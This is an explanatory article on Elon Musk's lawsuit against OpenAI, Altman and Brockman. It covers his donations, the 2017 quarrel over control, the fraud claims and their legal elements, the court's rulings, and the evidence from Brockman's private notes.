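# Musk's withdrawal of his fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman

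## The dispute between Musk and OpenAI, 2015 to mid-2024

On 24 April 2026, the Friday before jury selection, a federal judge in Oakland, California, let Elon Musk drop his claims of fraud and constructive fraud against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk had asked to drop them to "streamline" the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). Two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The judge dismissed both on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late.

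In the fraud claim, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of obtaining his donations by promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit when they did not intend to keep that promise. Lawyers also call this promissory fraud. Constructive fraud is gaining an advantage by misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty, even without intending to deceive them. Breach of charitable trust is using assets for something other than the charitable purpose for which a donor gave them. Unjust enrichment is keeping a benefit that came from another person when keeping it would be unfair. Of the four claims, fraud depends most on what Altman and Brockman intended when they made their promises, which go back to the founding of OpenAI.

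### The founding and Musk's donations

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that somebody was going to build very powerful AI and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Musk was alarmed that Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. The two men, with Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, set up OpenAI that December as a Delaware nonprofit, and Musk and Altman became its co-chairs. In its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit committed its property irrevocably to charitable purposes, ruled out private gain, and promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", a qualification that left it considerable discretion. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still exists alongside the company that grew out of it.

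Musk already had doubts about OpenAI's structure in 2015. In an email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) later published with a timeline of the dispute, he suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

OpenAI was supposed to be funded by donations, and it announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion. It received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its court filing (OpenAI, 2025). Musk was one of the largest donors, though accounts of the case differ on whether he gave $38 million or $44 million.

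The higher number comes from his first lawsuit. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) lists over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017, about $3.5 million for 2018 and $3.48 million for 2019, and puts the total up to September 2020 at more than $44 million. It lists the rent he paid on OpenAI's first offices as an additional contribution. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used the lower number, roughly $38 million, in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Her figure includes $12.7 million in rent over four years. The remaining $25 million or so in cash fits the quarterly payments of $5 million, lasting about a year, that Courthouse News reported from the testimony of Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall.

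The gap between Musk's total and the judge's is probably much smaller than the $19 million implied by a literal reading of his first complaint, on which he claimed $44 million before rent and the judge found $25 million before rent. The only payments she recorded after February 2018 were for rent, just under $10 million in all, and the amounts Musk listed for 2018 and 2019 look very much like that rent. A later version of his complaint, reposted by HackerNoon, mentions the lease in the same passage as the $44 million total. If both totals include rent, the difference of about $6 million lies in 2016 and 2017, for which Musk claimed about $35 million and the judge's figures come to about $28 million. He gave only yearly sums for that period, so it is hard to tell what the extra money was. Under oath, Musk gave the lower total, saying, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million,"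 according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Three years earlier, he had posted online that he contributed $100 million.

In a January 2026 filing that Business Recorder covered, Musk called the agreed sum 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding. But it is a little under 30% of everything donors gave up to 2020.

Musk sent his cash to OpenAI through intermediaries. The first was YC.org, which took in money on OpenAI's behalf while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. These funds legally own the gifts they receive, and the donor can only advise where the money should go next. OpenAI's lawyers later argued on this basis that Musk had never made a cash donation to OpenAI.

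### The quarrel over control, 2017 and 2018

By 2017 the founders had realized that donations would not pay for the computers they wanted. In July, Sutskever wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine with roughly the range of abilities a person has), could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than they could raise as a charity. All four men discussed a for-profit structure, and the two sides have since given different accounts of those talks.

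According to OpenAI, Musk agreed over the summer that a for-profit was the next step, then demanded most of the shares, control of the company and the chief executive post. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, as the proposed new home for the project. OpenAI compiled the timeline as a litigant and chose which emails to include, but the emails support much of its account. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", adding in the same sentence that this would change quickly. He pictured a board of twelve or more members, four of whom he would appoint.

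On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his plan gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, whatever he intended now. Musk answered the same day that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would provide no more money until they had firmly committed to stay.

Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority was meant to shrink fast as other investors came in, and that his colleagues went back on an agreement because they wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. The judge recorded that Musk had insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a philanthropic endeavour. Judging by the emails, he seems to have been willing to accept a for-profit company that he controlled at the start, but he refused to keep funding colleagues who might start one without him.

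Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they would keep the nonprofit. Whether they meant it became the core of the fraud claim, and Brockman's private notes were important evidence. Meanwhile, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would supply the money, but the others did not want to work at Tesla. At the end of January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. He resigned from the board three weeks later, on 20 February according to the judge and 21 February according to OpenAI. He continued to pay OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

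### The for-profit arm, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI still needed capital, and companies such as Microsoft would invest billions only for a return (Fortune, 2025). In March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the OpenAI nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary through a management company that it owned. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement beforehand, and Musk asked only that OpenAI state clearly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

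The arrangement appeared less modest than the announcement suggested. According to the judge's order on FindLaw, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new entity. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk's lead lawyer later argued that the founders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" from this point on.

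Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and could receive up to $20 billion in profits. It invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with its return capped at $12 billion. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it invested $10 billion more, with a cap of $60 billion that was to rise each year from 2025. Under the accompanying agreements, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained increasing rights to sell what OpenAI built. OpenAI remained a charity controlling a company with capped investor returns until October 2025, when a recapitalization turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

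Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit in 2023. It competes directly with OpenAI, which has argued in every round of the litigation that the lawsuit is a rival's attempt to slow down the market leader. That may well be part of his motive, but it has no bearing on whether anyone misled him in 2017.

### The first lawsuit and the stages of a civil case

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. His case rested on an alleged contract, the "Founding Agreement", under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity and would publish its technology unless safety weighed against it. He alleged that OpenAI broke this agreement in 2023, when it kept the design of its new model, GPT-4, secret and let Microsoft profit from it. He argued that GPT-4 was already an AGI and so fell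 outside Microsoft's licence.

Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* that Musk had not produced any such agreement, an obvious weakness in his case. He pieced it together from the certificate of incorporation and from emails. In one email, from June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Musk brought five claims: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (which can hold people to a promise that someone relied on, even without a contract), breach of fiduciary duty (disloyalty by someone with a legal duty to put another's interests first), unfair competition, and accounting (a demand that OpenAI show what it had done with his money). He did not claim fraud. He hinted at bad faith by writing that Altman had "purported" to share his fears about AI, but he sued OpenAI for breaking its word in 2023,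 not for never having meant to keep it. He wanted the court to make OpenAI go on publishing its research and to stop it from using the nonprofit's assets for the gain of Microsoft or any individual. According to Trellis' *Musk v. Altman*, he also asked for damages, which he said he would give to charity. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's reply called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

Understanding what Musk did next, and most of what followed over the next two years, requires knowing the order in which an American civil case runs. It begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff, the person suing, sets out the facts as he sees them and lists his claims. Each claim names a legal wrong with its own set of elements, all of which the plaintiff must prove to win on that claim. The same story can support many claims, so Musk could allege much the same betrayal in 5 claims in February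 2024 and in 26 by November.

The defendant's first chance to end the case is a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes, without requiring proof, that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a wrong that the law recognises. If a claim survives, the parties move on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

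After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because no material fact is in real dispute. At this stage the judge looks at actual evidence, but reads it in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion. A claim can therefore pass both tests and still be weak, because passing means only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff.

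The case then goes to trial to decide whether the defendant is liable. If the plaintiff wins, the court orders a remedy, such as requiring the defendant to pay money or to do or undo something. Throughout the case, the defendant can also argue that the plaintiff sued too late under the statute of limitations, the law that sets how long a person has to sue after a wrong or its discovery.

Musk's lawyers withdrew his entire state suit on Tuesday 11 June 2024, the day before the scheduled hearing on the demurrer, so the court never ruled on it. ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* reports that they gave no reason and that most legal experts had thought his claims unlikely to succeed. His lawyers may have withdrawn the case because they expected to lose the next day, but this is a guess based on the timing.

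Because no judge had ruled on the merits, the withdrawal left Musk free to sue again over the same events. He did so within eight weeks, in federal court and with new lawyers. His second *Complaint* of 2024, filed on 5 August, listed promissory fraud as its first claim.

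## The fraud claims as first pleaded, August 2024 to May 2025

Musk made 15 claims in his federal complaint of 5 August 2024. The first three were promissory fraud, constructive fraud, and aiding and abetting fraud. Breach of contract, the first claim in his state lawsuit, was now sixth. He had previously alleged that a promise was broken in 2023, but he now alleged that Altman and Brockman had never meant to keep it. He called OpenAI's charitable purpose "the hook for Altman's long con".

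In October, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new case. Its lawyers wrote that Musk had "larded" his defunct Founding Agreement claim with allegations of fraud, racketeering and false advertising, according to Fortune (2024). About five weeks later, Musk replaced the complaint with a longer one, so OpenAI had to file a new motion.

### From 15 claims to 26

Musk filed the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) on 14 November with two new plaintiffs, his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. The complaint grew from 15 claims to 26 and from 83 pages to 107, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). It added Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton as defendants. Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Templeton, a Microsoft executive, had been an observer on OpenAI's board.

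The August complaint had made 15 claims. Most of the new ones concerned competition law, but the addition that eventually mattered most was breach of charitable trust. The table groups the 26 claims and shows where they stood after Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions to dismiss.

| Group | Claims in November 2024 | Position after 1 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (5) | Breach of an express contract; breach of an implied contract; breach of the duty of good faith that comes with any contract; unjust enrichment; interference with a contract | Implied contract and unjust enrichment survived. Interference survived against Microsoft only. Express contract fell for good, and good faith fell with permission to try again. |
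| Fraud (3) | Fraud; constructive fraud; aiding and abetting fraud | Fraud and constructive fraud survived. Aiding and abetting fraud fell. |
| Trust and duty (5) | Breach of charitable trust; aiding and abetting a breach of duty to Musk; three claims on behalf of OpenAI itself | Charitable trust survived. Aiding and abetting survived against Microsoft only. The three claims on OpenAI's behalf fell. |
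| Racketeering (2) | Racketeering; conspiracy | Both fell, with permission to try again. |
| Antitrust and unfair competition (9) | Eight claims about monopoly, exclusive dealing, pricing and similar conduct; one about people serving on the boards of competitors | The claim about boards fell in March 2025. The other eight were on hold. |
| Advertising (2) | False advertising under federal law; the same under California law | The California claim fell. Musk lost his part of the federal claim, but xAI kept its part. |

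Musk brought his central claims, fraud and constructive fraud, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI nonprofit, the charity whose purpose he said he wanted to defend. He accused OpenAI's for-profit entities, and from November also Microsoft, only of helping with the fraud.

### What Musk had to prove for fraud

To establish fraud in California, a plaintiff must show a false statement or a concealment, knowledge that the statement was false, an intent to make the plaintiff rely on it, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. Gonzalez Rogers took these five elements from *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 decision of the state's supreme court, when she ruled on the claims in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

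A promise fits the first element awkwardly because it concerns the future, so it is neither true nor false when someone makes it. But a promise also implies that the speaker intends to keep it, and that can be false. If Altman meant in September 2017 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and changed his mind in 2018, he would have told Musk the truth, and any complaint Musk had would be about a broken contract or a breached trust. If Altman had already decided otherwise when he wrote, he would have committed fraud. OpenAI's later conduct could look the same in both cases, so its dealings with Microsoft from 2019 onwards could not settle the question by themselves.

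In his August complaint, Musk alleged lies spanning almost four years, from Altman's email of May 2015, which proposed that the technology should belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", to the announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019. They included statements in the launch announcement of December 2015 and OpenAI's charter of 2018, and Altman's early assurance that the new laboratory would support regulation. In November Musk centred the fraud claim on a few days in September 2017, just after his ultimatum over funding. Altman replied to the ultimatum the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman soon wrote in similar terms. Another of the alleged assurances came from an email of 22 September, in which Zilis, who would later become a co-plaintiff, told Musk that Altman was "great with keeping" OpenAI a nonprofit.

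Musk treated Altman's sentence as more of a promise than it was, since Altman expressed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure but did not promise never to change it. In the complaint's contract claim, Musk stated that Altman "made a firm commitment" to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", but both phrases come from Musk's own ultimatum, not from Altman's answer. Still, Altman was replying to a demand for exactly that commitment, and a jury could reasonably read his answer as a yes.

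Knowledge was the hardest element. Musk alleged that "non-profit" and "open source" were "philanthropic hooks" to attract wealthy donors and talented scientists to a start-up that otherwise had no chance against Google. He relied mainly on a November 2015 email in which Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group concerned with humanity winning, and added that this was probably the best way "to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". Musk wrote that Brockman had "essentially admitted" the scheme. That seems to overstate the email, since a person can sincerely believe in a neutral laboratory and also expect it to recruit well.

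The events of 2017 were better evidence. Musk alleged that by that summer Altman and Brockman were pressing him to convert OpenAI into a for-profit in which they would hold significant equity. This gave them a motive to mislead him only weeks before the assurances, although it is also consistent with their having lost the argument and given way. The company that became the for-profit arm dates from 19 September 2018, when it was called SummerSafe, L.P. That was a year after the assurances, long enough for an honest change of mind. Fortune's article on OpenAI's October motion likewise said that Musk would struggle to prove a plan to defraud him from the founding without clear evidence. He did not have such evidence in 2024, and Brockman's private notes emerged only later.

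Intent to induce reliance was much easier to allege. Musk had told Altman and Brockman in writing that his money depended on their answer, so they almost certainly knew what it would lead him to do.

To show justifiable reliance, Musk alleged that he took the assurances in good faith and kept paying. But he knew what his colleagues wanted, because Zilis had described their proposed corporate structure to him in August 2017. He answered, "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." OpenAI could fairly ask why, knowing this, he thought a cheerful email settled the matter. Musk could answer that he had demanded a commitment because he knew what they wanted.

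Musk alleged as damage that he gave OpenAI another $10,275,000 after the assurances and also paid for its "pricey lease and overhead". The figure probably does not describe new cash donations. It exactly matches the total of his regular monthly payments from October 2017 to September 2020, as listed in the August complaint (three of $235,000 and 33 of $290,000, excluding an extra $100,000 in February 2018). If these were the rent payments, Musk counted the lease twice, and the September assurances brought OpenAI three years of office space and very little else from him. Even at face value, the sum is less than a quarter of what he said he had given in total. Focusing on September 2017 made the alleged lie more specific but reduced the loss it could have caused.

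On both fraud claims, Musk sought much more than the return of his donations. He asked the court to impose a constructive trust on the defendants' gains, which would treat the gains as property they held for someone else. He also asked for punitive damages on both claims, but not on his unjust enrichment claim.

### Constructive fraud

Musk could win on constructive fraud without proving Altman's or Brockman's state of mind. Gonzalez Rogers listed four elements: a fiduciary or confidential relationship, which creates a special duty; an act, omission or concealment that breaches that duty; reliance; and damage. Musk pleaded that the defendants were liable for any advantage they had gained by misleading him "regardless of whether they intended to deceive him".

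He had to prove the special duty instead. People who negotiate at arm's length normally do not owe each other such a duty, and someone who accepts a donation does not automatically owe one to the donor. Musk relied partly on a section of California's Business and Professions Code about soliciting money for charity. He argued that a charity and the people who raise money for it must use a gift for the purpose they declared when they asked for it.

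He also relied here on a broader set of promises than in the fraud claim, covering the charity's ownership of the technology, open publication except where it would be dangerous, priority for safety, and pay for researchers that did not depend on what they built. One promise was in tension with the rest of his case. Musk pleaded that any for-profit entity supporting OpenAI, if he and the defendants later agreed to one, would have a "fixed maximum return", though he added that they never agreed to one. The term shows that he was not alleging a promise never to have a for-profit arm.

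A jury that believed Altman was sincere in 2017 would have to reject the fraud claim but could still find constructive fraud. If OpenAI owed Musk no special duty, only the constructive fraud claim would fail.

### Pleading fraud in detail

In most federal cases, a plaintiff only has to give a short and plain statement of the claim. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets a stricter standard for fraud. The plaintiff must describe the circumstances "with particularity", which judges usually take to mean who said what, when, where and how, and why it was false. An accusation of fraud can damage a reputation before anyone proves it, and a defendant cannot properly answer a vague accusation.

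The rule makes an exception for intent and knowledge, which a plaintiff may allege in general terms because he seldom has access to the defendant's private thoughts and papers before discovery. This suited Musk well, because he had dated emails from named people to supply the detail required elsewhere but could not yet document the defendants' intent and knowledge.

### The preliminary injunction, March 2025

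Before Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled on any of the claims, Musk, Zilis and xAI asked her for a preliminary injunction, an order barring OpenAI from certain actions until the trial. At a three-hour hearing on 4 February 2025, she criticised their filings as vague and broad but added that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

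Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction a month later, in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. She considered four requests, and three failed badly. xAI wanted to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles, and xAI had itself raised more than $11 billion. The request about overlapping boards came too late because Hoffman and Templeton had already left OpenAI's board. Musk and Zilis also wanted to block deals in which OpenAI's insiders had a financial interest, but they had no right to sue on that ground.

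The remaining request, to stop OpenAI from turning into a for-profit, was a much closer question and depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or a contract. No signed agreement or gift document set out any conditions, so Gonzalez Rogers went through the emails. She found them "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence anyone had solicited Musk's money on these terms. But there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

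Most of her other findings on this request favoured Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed, protecting it would be in the public interest, and it would not be unfair to keep OpenAI in its existing form for a short time, because Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intent to enrich themselves. She agreed that using public money, in the form of tax deductions, to fund a charity's conversion into a business would do irreparable harm. But she said Musk had weakened this part of his case on 10 February, when he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets.

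For the purposes of the injunction motion, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim, as a settlor, a person who creates a trust by giving property to it. But he had not shown that a trust probably existed. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, wrongly took the judge to mean that an injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had standing. The law professor Joseph Grundfest was closer in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), where he read the order to mean that there "might well be" a trust but that the court needed more evidence.

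To get that evidence sooner, Gonzalez Rogers offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the trust claim and possibly the related contract claims, with everything else on hold. She thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Her offer did not mention fraud. The two sides then sent her competing lists of claims for the first phase, and she adopted OpenAI's, which included the fraud claims. OpenAI presumably hoped to get them dismissed early.

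### The order of 1 May 2025

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the first-phase claims on 1 May 2025, without a hearing. The headline of Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) is fair for the claims she considered, but nine others were left for a later phase. Including her March rulings, she had now dismissed ten of the 26 claims, three of them with permission to amend, and seven had survived against at least one defendant.

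She dismissed the express contract claim because emails from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to a contract stated in words. The implied contract claim went forward because the parties' conduct could have created such a contract. The claim about good faith merely repeated the implied contract claim. Unjust enrichment survived because Musk had adequately pleaded the conduct behind it. For OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, that conduct was the alleged breach of the implied contract, constructive fraud and fraud, so the fraud allegations supported this claim as well as the two fraud claims.

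The false advertising claim under California law failed because of Musk's own chronology. He alleged that he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the public announcement that had allegedly misled him, and his exhibits showed that he had helped write that announcement. The racketeering claim required him to show that the defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of crimes, but developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not crimes.

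Musk and Zilis had also brought derivative claims, in which a person sues on an organisation's behalf. They accused Altman and Brockman of disloyalty and self-dealing at OpenAI's expense, and accused the for-profit entities and Microsoft of helping with the disloyalty. California law allows a nonprofit's members to bring such claims, and Musk and Zilis argued that they had been members while they were directors. Gonzalez Rogers had held in March that former membership was not enough. Because Musk had left in 2018 and Zilis in 2023, she dismissed the last of these claims for the same reason, after which Musk could sue OpenAI only for wrongs to himself.

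She dismissed the claim for aiding and abetting fraud against both Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit entities. Musk placed the false promises between 2015 and early 2019, but Microsoft did nothing that could count as helping OpenAI towards a for-profit structure until July 2019, and nobody can assist a false promise after it has been made. Even if Microsoft learned about the promises when it investigated OpenAI before investing, this would not show that it knew they had been lies. The fraud claim against the for-profit entities failed because Musk had described them as extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent cannot aid and abet itself. The separate claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust survived, since such a breach can continue for years.

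Gonzalez Rogers allowed the fraud claim to proceed in a single paragraph of her ruling. She recalled that she had called the existence of binding promises a toss-up, but on a motion to dismiss she had to take Musk's allegations as true. He had alleged that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit in order to obtain his contributions, and that they wanted the money for a for-profit venture that would enrich them. She found the statements specific enough for Rule 9(b) and more than "puffery", the vague boasting on which no sensible person relies. She also allowed the constructive fraud claim to proceed because Musk had adequately alleged a special duty arising from a contract or a charitable trust. That claim therefore depended on the question she had called a toss-up, since without a contract or a trust the duty she had recognised would not exist.

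OpenAI also argued that Musk had brought the fraud claim too late. It said the three-year limit ran from 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity, and so expired in 2022, about two years before Musk sued. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the email "did not relate to OpenAI, Inc.", the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises. She therefore could not decide, "on this record", that the claim was too late, but she did not find that it was in time either.

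Her distinction between the nonprofit and its subsidiary is defensible but narrow. In 2019 the nonprofit still existed and controlled the new company, so Musk could have read the email and believed that the promise was being kept. But he could also see from it that OpenAI now had a business in which investors could make a profit, and by his own account the transfer of technology and staff to that business was part of the wrong. In his August complaint, Musk had cited the same email as another false reassurance, because Altman wrote in it that the new company would put OpenAI's mission above returns for investors. The judge could not determine from the complaint whether the email had reassured Musk or put him on notice, because that depended on what he understood at the time. The question of whether he had sued too late came up again at trial and ended the case.

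Musk filed a *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) on 22 May, the judge's deadline. He kept the claims for fraud and constructive fraud and dropped the one for aiding and abetting fraud. He also left in the claim for breach of an express contract, perhaps to preserve it for an appeal, although the judge had dismissed it for good.

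## The evidence of deception and the ruling that a jury should weigh it, October 2025 to January 2026

When Musk sued in 2024, he could quote what Altman and Brockman had told him but had little evidence of what they were telling each other. He got more through discovery, when OpenAI had to hand over Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. All three men also gave depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and some of Musk's answers helped OpenAI.

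Gonzalez Rogers had ordered Musk to choose between his claims for unjust enrichment and breach of an implied contract, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. He had four claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in the first phase: fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 17 October, those defendants asked for summary judgment on all four.

### OpenAI's motion

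In the motion, OpenAI (2025) gave the most space to the charitable trust claim. It argued that Musk had no standing, because the donor-advised funds and YC.org owned his cash by the time they passed it on. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court stopped a donor from suing the fund that managed his gifts. OpenAI argued that even a direct donor could sue in California only if he had kept a right to get his property back, and that Musk had disclaimed any such right. It also denied that there was a trust, arguing that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one and that the restrictions Musk named only repeated OpenAI's public commitments.

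OpenAI's position on donors was close to the usual rule. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends its money can generally only stop giving. The exception is a donor the charity lied to when it took the gift. If OpenAI had won on standing, Musk would have depended heavily on the fraud claim.

The constructive fraud claim would probably have failed if the trust claim did, since Musk said that OpenAI's special duty to him came from the same donations. On the unjust enrichment claim, OpenAI argued that Musk could not seek restitution for the same conduct he was suing over as fraud. It added that such a claim requires both sides to have expected payment, which a donor does not, and that the two-year time limit ran from his last payment in September 2020.

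One of OpenAI's three arguments against the fraud claim was that no one had made a definite promise. It said Altman's email about his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, and the similar messages that Zilis passed on, were "at best, expressions of present feeling". It cited a 1996 case in which a judge found a statement that someone was "committed" to a company too vague to support a fraud claim. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can lie about their present feelings. If Brockman said he would like to keep the nonprofit when he wanted a for-profit, he misstated a fact about himself.

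OpenAI then argued that Musk had not relied on the assurances and so could not have been deceived by them. He testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and OpenAI said he had stopped his large donations that August, a month before the assurances.

The same testimony supported OpenAI's last argument, that Musk had sued too late. If he suspected fraud in 2017, his three-year deadline to sue passed in 2020. OpenAI also repeated its earlier argument that the three years began in 2019 at the latest. Musk could not simply deny his suspicions, because they explained why he had demanded a commitment. He needed a jury to believe that Altman and Brockman had talked him out of them, and that he had no good reason to suspect fraud again until after August 2021, three years before he sued.

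### Brockman's notes

Musk's new evidence was strongest on intent, although OpenAI did not make lack of intent a separate ground of its motion. In the earliest of the main entries, from September 2017, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would damage both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

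Brockman explained the entry at his deposition, quoted at length in Heath (2026), *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. He said OpenAI's mission was his primary consideration and a financial reward was secondary, although it "definitely mattered". The entry is good evidence of a motive but poor evidence of deception, because Musk was openly negotiating for a majority of a new for-profit that month, and Brockman was probably thinking about his own share of a company they were all discussing.

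Altman and Brockman gave their assurances on 21 and 22 September. The most damaging notes come from 6 November, about six weeks later. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He went on:

- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit";
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie";
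- "the true answer is that we want him out".

He also expected "a very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He wrote that Musk would then "correctly" complain that the founders "weren't honest with him in the end", because they had "still" wanted a for-profit, only one that left Musk out.

Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a private confession. On 16 January 2026, the day after the judge's order, OpenAI published longer extracts with its own account of what Brockman meant. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time, and promising not to recruit colleagues away. By this account, Brockman was considering those terms on 6 November, and he and Sutskever never accepted them because they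 thought it would be deceptive to accept and later start a for-profit without Musk's approval.

This explains the line about a lie quite well. Brockman was giving a reason not to make a promise he might break, and in the next lines he drafted something more truthful to tell Musk: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He would have had little reason to draft that if he had already decided to deceive Musk.

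OpenAI's explanation fits the line about honesty less well. The word "still" suggests that Brockman had wanted a for-profit all along, and he expected Musk to be right to complain. OpenAI also maintains that the founders had shared this preference with Musk and his staff. If so, it is hard to see what Brockman thought they had not been honest about. He may have been imagining how a later conversion would look, but a jury could read the line less generously. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that covered the ruling, likewise says that his notes allow several interpretations, some perhaps innocuous.

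The founders met Musk around the same time and told him that they wanted to raise money within the nonprofit. Brockman was pleased with the meeting and wrote afterwards that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the longer extract this reads more like a decision not to convert it without Musk, since Brockman had just written that they now had a goal and could show Musk that they could raise money. Musk's lawyers used the passage as a sign of guilt over a plan, which is how it sounds out of context.

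The decision does not seem to have been very firm. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". Yet in January 2018 he still told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its "biggest tool".

That January statement is probably a better candidate for a lie than the September assurances on which Musk based his complaint, because Brockman made it after writing the incriminating notes. But Brockman promised only to try, and OpenAI says that he and the others spent those months trying to raise donations. The statement also came so late that the only money Musk is known to have provided afterwards was rent.

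The notes are much less useful against Altman. On 6 November, Brockman recorded him as saying that he held his views weakly and that, if the other two would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". This shows that Altman was willing to change course, but he could still have been sincere in September. Musk also had circumstantial evidence from March 2018, a few weeks after he left the board, when Altman told Microsoft about plans for a "new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The speed of the change is suspicious, but six months had passed since Altman's email, and OpenAI had lost its best-known donor by then.

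### What Musk knew

The longer extracts also damaged Musk's account of what he had wanted. His lawyers said in a court filing that he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from Brockman's notes of a call in September 2017, in which Musk wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company. He did say that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Gonzalez Rogers cited the phrase "philanthropic endeavor" in her order to show that Musk had insisted on a philanthropic OpenAI, but didn't mention that he had been talking about a move to a for-profit.

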